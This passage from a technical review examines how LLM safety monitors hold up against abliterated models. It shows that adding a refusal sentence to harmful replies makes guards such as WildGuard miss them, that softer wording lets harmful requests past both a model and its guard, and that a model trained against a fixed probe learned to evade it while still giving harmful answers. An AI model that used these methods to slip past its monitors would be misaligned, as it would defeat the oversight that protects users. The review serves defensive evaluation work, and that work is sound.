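The Jev study has a larger sample and reports the effect on harmless requests, but its protected model was not abliterated. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes a question written by a developer and returns a probability. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used it to estimate whether a prompt was harmful, and blocked prompts that scored at least 0.5. They also tried a tiered version that blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more, passed those scoring below 0.3, and let the model reply to the rest before Jev checked the reply.

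| | Harmful requests answered, of 720 | Harmless requests not answered, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Prompt check | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered check | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

Of the four conditions, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study covers only the original model with and without a monitor. It has no abliterated model, though readers could easily think it does, because the drop from 527 to 17 is what they would expect from a monitor in front of an uncensored model. The protected model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari never describe as uncensored or abliterated. Qwen's developers add "Instruct" to the names of their chat models, so the name suggests a base model, which would not have gone through the usual refusal training. That would help explain why it answered so many harmful requests, though it left 193 of the 720 unanswered.

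Because the outcomes are separate, the published counts also show what the monitor added. The prompt check blocked 698 harmful requests, of which the model would have answered 510 and refused 188. It caught 510 of the 527 harmful requests that the model would have answered, a recall of 96.8%, compared with 96.9% overall. On these prompts, the monitor was about equally good at catching requests that this model would answer and requests it would refuse.

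But 24 more harmless questions also went unanswered, including "What is suicide?" The measured refusal rate was 10.8%. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere between 7.5% and 15.3%. The questions were chosen for their alarming vocabulary, so ordinary users would presumably meet fewer refusals.

The tiered check blocks fewer harmless questions than a single prompt check but answers somewhat more harmful ones. Raising the single check's threshold can have the same effect. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised it until the single check also blocked 4.0% of harmless questions, that check let through 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 5.6% for the tiered check. Retuning the tiered check as well reduced its figure to 3.9%, so it had only a small advantage when both checks blocked the same share of harmless questions.

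Even the retuned figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. In a separate test, they tuned the thresholds on 60% of the prompts, capping refusals of harmless prompts at 10%. On the remaining 40%, both kinds of check refused 14%, and the tiered one had no advantage.

The results also differed between the two sources of harmful requests. With the prompt check in place, the model answered 2 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a collection published in 2023, and 15 of 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest. Jev's scores averaged 0.98 for the AdvBench requests and 0.87 for the XSTest ones. If the test had used only AdvBench, the system would have appeared to stop 99.6% of harmful requests.

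### Familiar prompts and new ones

Public test sets become less informative as monitors' developers train on them or on similar prompts. Young (2025) tested for this effect in ten guard models on their own, with no model to protect, by comparing their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young reports that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%.

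These accuracy figures overstate the effect for some guards because the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would get 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a 31-point drop unrelated to familiarity. The last two columns below show approximate accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set, calculated using the paper's figure for each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts. The ranges allow for any result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

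| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the drop is real and very large. For Llama Guard 3, the reported 26-point drop almost disappears, since it missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in either set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for generalising best, was equally mediocre on both. It also gave the correct label to only about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. (The paper's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, so the recalculated figures are approximate.)

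Familiarity could plausibly explain the two large drops, but the new prompts were also written to be harder. If difficulty alone explained the drops, we might expect all four guards to do worse on the new prompts, and two did not. This is only weak evidence for familiarity, because Llama Guard 3 already scored so low that its score could not fall much further. Young accepts that the data can't prove that any guard trained on the public prompts, and that the study's author may have favoured styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

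A cleaner test would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and proportion of harmless requests, so that familiarity is the main difference between the sets. Anyone testing a monitor on an abliterated model can do this with little effort by writing a few hundred requests on the same topics as a public collection and keeping them unpublished. A monitor that does much worse on these than on the public prompts has probably learned the public collection.

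## Does it matter what the monitor reads?

Abliteration changes the protected model's replies and activations but not the requests it receives, so its effect on a monitor depends on which of these the monitor reads.

### Prompt monitors

As the 100-request example showed, a prompt monitor flags the same requests whichever model it is paired with. If a prompt monitor "blocks 60% of harmful requests on an uncensored model", that figure therefore depends only on the monitor and the prompts.

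Sending the requests a monitor misses to the abliterated model shows what those misses lead to. Suppose two prompt monitors each miss 40 of the 100 requests, but not the same 40. The abliterated model replies to all of them, and a judge finds 30 harmful replies among the first monitor's misses and 10 among the second's. Both monitors have a recall of 60%, but the first monitor's misses lead to three times as many harmful replies, perhaps because the second mostly misses vague requests that produce nothing usable. These counts also depend on how much relevant information the model can provide.

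In longer conversations, a prompt monitor's verdicts can depend on the model. If the monitor reads the whole conversation, its input includes the model's earlier replies, and a harmful first answer may make the next request easier to flag. The replies also affect what users write next, since they may rephrase a request after a refusal or ask for more detail after an answer. A test of multi-turn conversations therefore has to generate them with the model in question instead of replaying a fixed list of prompts.

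### Ablated models as a source of harmful replies

Because ordinary models supply few harmful replies, researchers use ablated models to write them, both for testing monitors and for training them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, used an abliterated model based on Qwen3-8B to write harmful answers for training an activation probe. The probe was meant to measure how strongly the activations of QwQ-32B, the much larger model inside an automated research assistant, indicated that a text was harmful. The full dataset had 3,780 harmful samples (harmful questions and helpful answers to them) and 5,017 harmless ones (refused harmful questions and ordinary conversations). The probe classified 91% of the held-out samples correctly, whereas always guessing "harmless" would have scored 57%.

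The 91% may overstate how well the probe recognises harm. In this data, an exchange that begins with a harmful question is labelled harmful if the model answers and harmless if it refuses, so a probe could separate the two groups just by detecting refusals. It could also rely on the abliterated model's writing style, if that model wrote only harmful replies. Having the same model also answer harmless questions, as Waibl and colleagues did with their uncensored model, would make it harder for the probe to rely on style.

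Ablation can also produce a harmful reply and a refusal to the same request from what is otherwise the same model. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used this to study what happens inside a model while it writes. They collected refusals of harmful requests, then ablated the refusal direction to get harmful replies, and added harmless replies to ordinary requests. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and calculated two directions:

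$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

The second subtraction uses replies to harmful requests on both sides, so most of what the requests have in common cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between refusing and complying. Anyone repeating this should run the finished replies through the unedited model, because activations recorded during ablation also lack the deleted direction.

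In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were almost at right angles. Chua and colleagues also examined three types of jailbreak that had succeeded against the ordinary model. Two of them kept the harm signal low while the model read the prompt, but the signal rose once the model began to write. It reached about the level of other harmful replies for one type and stayed weaker for the other. A probe that reads activations during the reply could therefore catch some requests that a probe on the prompt would miss.

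### Refusal phrases as a false sign of safety

A guard model can learn that refusal phrases mean safety if the harmful replies in its training data come from models that never refuse and the safe replies come from models that do. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals are almost never labelled harmful in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labelled "harmful".

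A reply can contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful, for instance when the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. To test guards on such replies, Feng and colleagues took harmful replies from existing test sets and added a short refusal sentence, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models from six families. For each guard, they counted the harmful replies that it had originally caught but classified as harmless with at least one of the added sentences. The table gives the results for 282 harmful replies with the sentence at the start. The last column shows the effect of a repair.

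| Guard model | Recall on unchanged replies | Lost after adding a refusal | Lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
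| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | Not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | Not repaired |

The losses are percentages of all 282 replies, so WildGuard's recall dropped from 67.4% to about 30%. Adding unrelated sentences had much less effect, with losses of 0.7% for WildGuard and about 5% for the two GuardReasoner models. The losses grew as the inserted text became a more complete refusal. A fragment with some of the same words but no refusal had no effect on WildGuard.

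The audited data probably explains much of this. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, the guards trained on the two audited sets, had three of the four largest losses. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe replies that redirect the user, explain a danger or offer other help, so its safe replies were no longer mostly refusals. The Nemotron guards' losses were close to those caused by unrelated sentences. But the guards also differ in size and underlying model, and the exact training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard isn't public. Training one guard on two versions of the same data would isolate the cause.

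Refusal sentences at the end of a reply can harm a guard just as much. On a second test set, they reduced WildGuard's performance by 59% and the small Llama Guard's by 39%. Young found that abliterated models often answer a request and then add a warning that contains a stock refusal phrase, so a guard with this weakness could miss those replies.

A test could also err in the other direction. Suppose WildGuard catches 67% of harmful replies without a refusal phrase and 30% of those with one. If 5% of an abliterated model's harmful replies contain such a phrase, recall is about 65%. If 60% of an ordinary model's harmful replies contain one, because it hedges before complying, recall is about 45%. The 5% and 60% are invented, but testers can easily measure the real shares and report recall separately for replies with and without refusal phrases.

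Feng and colleagues' repair switches off the parts of a guard that respond to the misleading phrases. They froze the guard's weights and used 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had fooled the guard to search for a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounted for the changed verdicts. The search also had to preserve the guard's normal verdicts. They then permanently disabled the selected components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. Across the seven repaired guards, the average loss fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked for sentences in other positions, although the search had used only sentences at the start.

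The paper describes normal performance as broadly preserved because average F1, a score that combines recall with precision, hardly changed. But for Llama Guard 3 1B, recall on unchanged replies rose from 64% to 77%, and the published scores imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. The repaired guard flags more replies of every kind, which may account for part of the improvement. Comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate would show how much.

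### Harm recognition after the edit

An activation probe is the only one of the three kinds of monitor that abliteration can disable directly. If a probe scores an activation by multiplying it with learned weights $w$, direction ablation changes the score to

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (r \cdot h)(w \cdot r)$$

The damage depends on $w \cdot r$, the overlap between the probe's direction $w$ and the refusal direction $r$. If the probe uses the refusal direction itself, every request scores 0 after the edit. If $w$ is at right angles to $r$, the subtraction doesn't change the score at that layer, though changes in earlier layers might still affect the score.

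Whether a probe still works after abliteration depends on how separately the model represents "this is harmful" and "I will refuse". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined the related question of how refusal is connected to a model's knowledge of right and wrong, using four open-weight models. In the most detailed experiments, on OLMo-3 7B, ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 0%. A probe that recognised moral content in text remained 100% accurate, and the model's score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 and 0.75). Only about a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay within the part of the activations that carried moral content, so deleting the direction left that content almost intact.

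This is weaker evidence about safety monitors than it may seem. The probe separated moral from neutral text, not harmful from harmless requests. It also scored 100% at all 25 checked stages of OLMo's training, so the task was probably too easy to reveal moderate damage. The same paper concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrower harm signal and that about three-quarters of their input comes from outside the moral representations. A monitor would need that harm signal, and the moral probe is poor evidence of whether it survives.

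*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested harm detection itself, comparing the base, ordinary chat and abliterated versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each version, it fitted probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested them on other prompts, including some from collections not used for fitting.

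The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best type of probe averaged 0.982, and its AUROC on each abliterated model was within 0.003 of its AUROC on the matching chat model. The abliterated models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, however, while a real monitor runs at one threshold with few false alarms. Llorente-Saguer's comparison of directions across model versions also gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for a simpler probe, one that uses the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. Working back from the published differences gives these approximate figures:

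| Model family | AUROC, chat | AUROC, abliterated | Recall, chat | Recall, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 64% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 82% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 83% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 75% | 71% |

Recall was 4 to 13 percentage points lower on every abliterated model, even where AUROC was the same. Part of this could be chance, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts. Still, the claim that detection survives abliteration is safer for how well a monitor ranks prompts than for how well it works in use.

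An earlier paper, Llorente-Saguer's *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a detector that needs no harmful examples. It flags prompts whose activations point in an unusual direction compared with those of 200 safe prompts. On two small Qwen models, its AUROC after abliteration was within 0.005 of its AUROC on the chat versions. But the later paper reports that punctuation alone almost separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because the harmful prompts, from AdvBench, all end in a full stop and the harmless ones typically don't. It therefore removed final punctuation. The earlier detector used the same two collections and read the activation at the last token. Unless those experiments also removed the punctuation, the detector may partly have been detecting full stops.

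### Where the probe reads

Llorente-Saguer's main probes combined activations from every token of the request, while the refusal direction comes from the last token before the reply begins. In the four chat models, the directions from these two sources were about 73 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.29, so removing the refusal direction left most of the harm direction in place. Within a single source, however, the signal was concentrated. A new probe fitted after removing the original probe's direction had an average AUROC of only 0.60.

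A probe that reads the last token before the reply is thus more vulnerable to abliteration than one that reads the request. Palani's Falcon probe reads that last token, which is a good reason to run it on an unedited copy of the model, as Palani did. But running it on a separate copy makes it a prompt monitor in practice. Editing the protected model can't change the probe's output, so the test doesn't show whether the probe would work on the abliterated model. The setup also takes more compute than a probe usually needs, because the system has to run a second copy of the model.

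In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) studied both positions in 15 chat models, none of them abliterated. They built 38 probes and compared each with the protected model's own refusals on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. For example, some harmful requests came with a respectable justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words.

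A model's refusals are also a detector of harmful prompts. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts (its recall) and 4.5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). To compare the probes with refusals fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. One of the probes, Latent Guard (2025), checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones.

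| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | Activations at the end of the request | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | Text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 40% |

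Neither probe outperformed the model's refusals when applied at the end of the request, and a simple text classifier did about as well as the better probe. Moving Latent Guard to the token just before the reply raised its recall from 23% to 44%. This gain could come from detecting harm better or from detecting that the model was about to refuse.

Mishra and colleagues answered this by using disagreements between models. Take the prompts that model A refuses and model B answers, or the reverse. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC of A's probe for picking out the prompts that A refused, and $\pi_B$ the same for B. If both probes only judged the request, they would rank these prompts alike. One ranking can't match two opposite sets of refusals, so a $\pi_A$ of 0.6 would come with a $\pi_B$ of 0.4, and

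$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

would be 0. If each probe follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive. For Latent Guard, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded prompts, where it caught the 44%, the figure just before the reply was 0.42, almost as high as for a direct estimate of the model's probability of refusing (0.49). Every probe that clearly beat the refusals overall also followed the model's decision.

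A probe that tracks a model's decision whether to refuse can still catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses, because it measures how close the model came to refusing. The scoring also favoured the probe, because the team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. An audit of 135 harmful prompts recorded as answered found that only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words, so much of the probe's advantage came from the phrase search's failure to detect them.

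A probe that judges the request can add something on the prompts that models refuse least often, an exception that doesn't show in the overall figures. When harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, models refused only 5% of them, while some probes at the end of the request caught up to 26%.

Latent Guard has a training problem like the one Feng and colleagues found in guard models. Its harmful examples are requests that the model refused, and its harmless examples are requests that it answered, so the probe cannot distinguish harm from refusal. Mishra and colleagues tried the original method's remedy, which includes adding harmful requests that the model had answered. But ordinary models answered so few that refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models. An abliterated model could supply many more answered harmful requests, although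 a probe trained on its activations might not suit the original model.

Running the same probe on the original and abliterated versions of a model would also test what the probe reads, which labelled prompts alone cannot do. A probe that tracks whether the model is about to refuse should largely stop working after abliteration, while one that responds to the request itself should keep working. This prediction is based on Mishra and colleagues' results on ordinary models, and Llorente-Saguer's figures support only the part about probes that respond to the request.

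### Training a model against a probe

Abliteration is a fairly mild test of a probe, because the edit aims to remove refusals and not to hide harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harsher one. The researchers began with an abliterated Llama 3 8B and tried to make it safe again without showing it any refusals. They fitted a probe to activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, then trained the model to write replies that the probe would score as harmless. If $z$ is the probe's score for a token and positive scores mean harmful, each token added

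$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

to the training penalty. A token with $z = 2$ costs 3, and any token at $-1$ or below costs nothing. A further penalty discouraged changes to ordinary answers.

The model learned to evade a fixed probe. The penalty fell to zero because the probe detected no harm, but the model's StrongREJECT score on harmful requests stayed above 0.40. Updating the probe after every training step sharply reduced harmful replies. The trained models also resisted a second abliteration, which changed their harm scores by between $-0.03$ and $+0.07$. The same edit raised the standard Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

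The safer models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were broken text.

Harm remained detectable in the trained Llama models' activations. Linear probes fitted from scratch to these models had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training. For a monitor, the difference between the old probes and these new ones matters most, because an old probe can stop flagging harmful replies after the model changes, even though the model still produces them and its activations still contain the information needed to detect them.

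Anyone testing a probe on an abliterated model can check for this by running the probe fitted to the original model, unchanged, on the edited model, and then fitting a new probe to the edited model. If only the new probe works, the edit has moved the signal and the monitor needs refitting. If neither works, the edit may have removed the signal or changed it into a form that this kind of probe can't read.

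## Does the score hold when the protected model can refuse?

Blocking a harmful request prevents a harmful answer only if the model would have answered it. An abliterated model that answers everything meets that condition for every request, but a model that can refuse meets it only for some. A monitor's score therefore holds for a model that can refuse only if the monitor catches the requests the model would answer about as often as those it would refuse. In the most detailed study so far, most monitors did not catch the two groups at similar rates.

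### Two kinds of recall

As before, $a$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers and $R_a$ the monitor's recall on them. If $R_r$ is its recall on the requests the model refuses, overall recall is the weighted average of the two:

$$R = a R_a + (1-a) R_r$$

Subtracting $R_a$ from both sides gives the amount by which overall recall overstates recall on answered requests:

$$R - R_a = (1-a)(R_r - R_a)$$

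If the monitor catches both kinds of request equally often, the difference is zero and a test on an abliterated model gives the right score, however often the original model refuses. If the model and the monitor tend to miss the same requests, $R_a$ is lower than $R_r$ and the test overstates the monitor's score. The error is largest for models that refuse almost everything, because $1-a$ is close to 1. It was 20 percentage points in the 100-request example.

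### One request, three wordings

Karne set out to measure $R_a$ in his September 2026 study, whose overall recall figures appeared earlier. The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight chat model from Google with its refusals intact. The 647 harmful requests came from three public collections, and a language model rewrote each one at three levels of explicitness. All three versions ask for the same thing, but the indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it.

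Two language models checked the rewrites, and two people checked a sample of 100 sets. One person judged that the underlying request stayed the same in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. Both usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33 sets, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons with the indirect version are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions. Karne also dropped 67 of the original 714 requests, including 29 that the rewriting model refused. Most of those 29 concerned biology, so the results provide little evidence about monitoring for biological weapons.

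Wording made a large difference to Gemma:

| Wording | Requests answered, of 647 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |

Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The softer versions might have been milder requests with harmless answers, so Karne had two automated graders compare each answer with the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). The two people who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

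### What the monitors caught

Karne tested four guard models that read the prompt, two probes that read Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which also reads activations. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows their recall at the indirect level.

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged, of 307 | Answered requests flagged, of 340 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
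| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard could be due to chance at this level, since the 95% interval for its ratio runs from 1.0 to 1.3, but the other gaps are too large to be due to chance. Access to Gemma's internals didn't help. The three monitors that read its activations caught at most 24% of the answered requests, although their AUROC at this level was between 0.83 and 0.92.

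The same pattern held at the direct and blunt levels, though the blunt figures come from only 12 answered requests. It also held when Karne changed the thresholds. At a nominal false positive rate of 10%, three of the guard models had ratios of 1.1 to 1.2, but Llama Guard 3 still had a ratio of 3.1, and few companies could accept blocking one in ten harmless requests.

Karne then repeated the guard-model tests with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. The guards' verdicts were the same as before, but Qwen3Guard's recall is about 36% on the requests Qwen3-32B answered, compared with 26% on those Gemma answered. A monitor's $R_a$ depends on the model it protects, so testers need to measure it separately for each model.

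The labels that define "answered" are imperfect. Karne's annotators agreed closely with each other on whether a reply complied, but only moderately with the automated judge (kappa of about 0.6). Most of the disagreements were over replies that the judge labeled evasive and the annotators labeled compliant, so some requests in the "refused" column probably belong in the "answered" column.

### From 74% to 39%

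The direct level is the closest to an ordinary test set, and there the choice of protected model matters a great deal for gpt-oss-safeguard. It flagged 74% of all 647 requests, 78% of those Gemma refused and 39% of the 71 Gemma answered. Converted to approximate counts:

| | Flagged | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma refused | 449 | 127 | 576 |
| Gemma answered | 28 | 43 | 71 |
| Total | 477 | 170 | 647 |

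This guard would score 74% if it protected a model that answered everything, but it catches only 39% of the requests that Gemma would answer. Gemma alone stops 89.0% of all requests, and adding the guard raises that to 93.4%, because only 28 of the guard's 477 blocks fall on requests that Gemma would have answered. With the same recall on those requests as overall, the guard would catch about 52 of them.

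This comparison is calculated from Karne's figures. His study used no abliterated model, and a real one might still refuse some of the requests. The calculation works for gpt-oss-safeguard because it reads only the prompt, but it would not be reliable for the probes.

Among the other guard models, recall at the direct level drops from 88% overall to 73% on answered requests for WildGuard, from 89% to 69% for Qwen3Guard, and from 77% to 35% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 is slightly ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard on overall recall and slightly behind it on answered requests, but this reversal is too small to mean much. With 71 answered requests, the 95% interval for gpt-oss-safeguard's 39% runs from about 29% to 51%. Its verdicts are also noisy because its scores cluster so close to the maximum that repeated runs disagreed on 17% to 25% of requests. Karne used the majority verdict from three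 runs.

At the indirect level, the same guard would score 59% in front of a model that answered everything and 55% in front of Gemma, a difference of only four points. So the overstatement depends on the wording of the test set as well as on the model and the monitor. For this guard, it is larger when requests are plainly worded.

Some tests show no overstatement. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari put Jev in front of a small Qwen model, it caught harmful requests about equally often overall whether the model answered or refused them. Jev blocked 347 of the 349 AdvBench requests that the model answered and 170 of the 171 that it didn't. On the unsafe half of XSTest, Jev blocked 163 of 178 answered requests (92%) and 18 of 22 refused ones (82%), so if anything it did better on the requests that the model answered.

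Two things probably explain the difference from Karne's results. Jev caught 97% of the harmful requests, which leaves little room for any gap. And the small Qwen model refused so seldom that its refusals may have had little to do with recognising harm. A monitor's score is most likely to be overstated when its recall is middling and the model it protects is well trained.

### Why they miss the same requests

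Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so when a request is worded more softly, the model answers it and the monitors let it through.

He first looked for this inside the models, using a harm direction like those discussed in the previous section. Along this direction, the indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 standard deviations above the typical harmless prompt, while those it answered averaged only 1.2. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The softer versions lay 3.8 standard deviations lower than the blunt ones. In Qwen3Guard, a separate model with its own harm direction, they lay 2.1 lower.

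These measurements show only that the readings are correlated. To test whether explicitness affects the guard's verdict, Karne changed the guard's activations without changing the text of the requests. He calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. From the other half, he took the indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added this difference to their activations. The table shows the share of these requests that the guard flagged.

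| What Karne added | Nothing | Half a step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from indirect to blunt | 26% | 91% | 100% |
| The same shift without its harm component | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Shift calculated from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random shift of the same size | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because rewriting a harmless request more bluntly doesn't make it harmful, yet the resulting change in the activations is enough to make the guard flag nearly everything. The random shifts show that the guard wasn't reacting to just any disturbance. But Karne tested only one guard and one kind of intervention, and harm information could remain in directions he did not remove. He describes the result as consistent with his explanation, not as proof of it.

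The explanation also doesn't fully account for the results at the direct level, where all the requests state their aim plainly but gpt-oss-safeguard still caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. Explicitness varies somewhat within a level, which may account for part of that difference, and the 71 answered requests may also be milder or more ambiguous than the rest. Karne checked whether topic could explain the gap at the indirect level by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled together, the four guard models caught refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones, depending on the category. This makes it unlikely that the gap comes from Gemma answering mild topics and the guards flagging severe ones, but requests can also differ in severity within a topic.

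### Retraining a guard

If a guard has learned to rely on wording, training it on different examples might correct that. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. After each round of training, he reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on WildChat.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest questions flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
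|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

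Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. It had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of these false positives and kept recall on answered requests at 89%, up from 24%. The original guard caught only 68% even when its threshold was relaxed to allow a 10% false positive rate.

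The remaining problem is false positives on harmless questions that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest. The retrained guard flagged 9.4% of them, compared with 0.4% before retraining. The last recipe in the table roughly halved that rate but lost some recall on persuasive requests in the other test sets.

Karne tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When he combined them with harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly and are labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe even when the request was harmful.

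The 89% probably overstates the retrained guard's performance a little, because the same language model rewrote both the training and test requests. The much smaller gain on the 24 other test sets, from 44% to 55%, better indicates how it would handle unfamiliar prompts. Llama Guard 3 improved even more on the held-out requests, from 5% to 91%, but then flagged 30% of the harmless XSTest questions.

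Karne acknowledges further limits. In the retraining experiments, he classified requests as answered based only on Gemma's behaviour, and he did not retrain any activation probes. Language models wrote and checked the rewrites, and people reviewed only a sample. All the requests were single messages in English. Gemma ran without a system prompt and with its reasoning mode off, and a product that uses either could refuse different requests.

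### Do layers fail independently?

A model that refuses and a monitor in front of it make up a two-layer defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of harmful inputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

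$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

At Karne's direct level, 43 of 647 requests (6.6%) get past both Gemma and gpt-oss-safeguard. Gemma answers 11.0% of requests and gpt-oss-safeguard misses about 26%, so if $\rho$ were zero, as people who recommend stacking safeguards often assume, the two shares would multiply to 2.9%. The observed rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, which is modest but more than doubles the number of failures.

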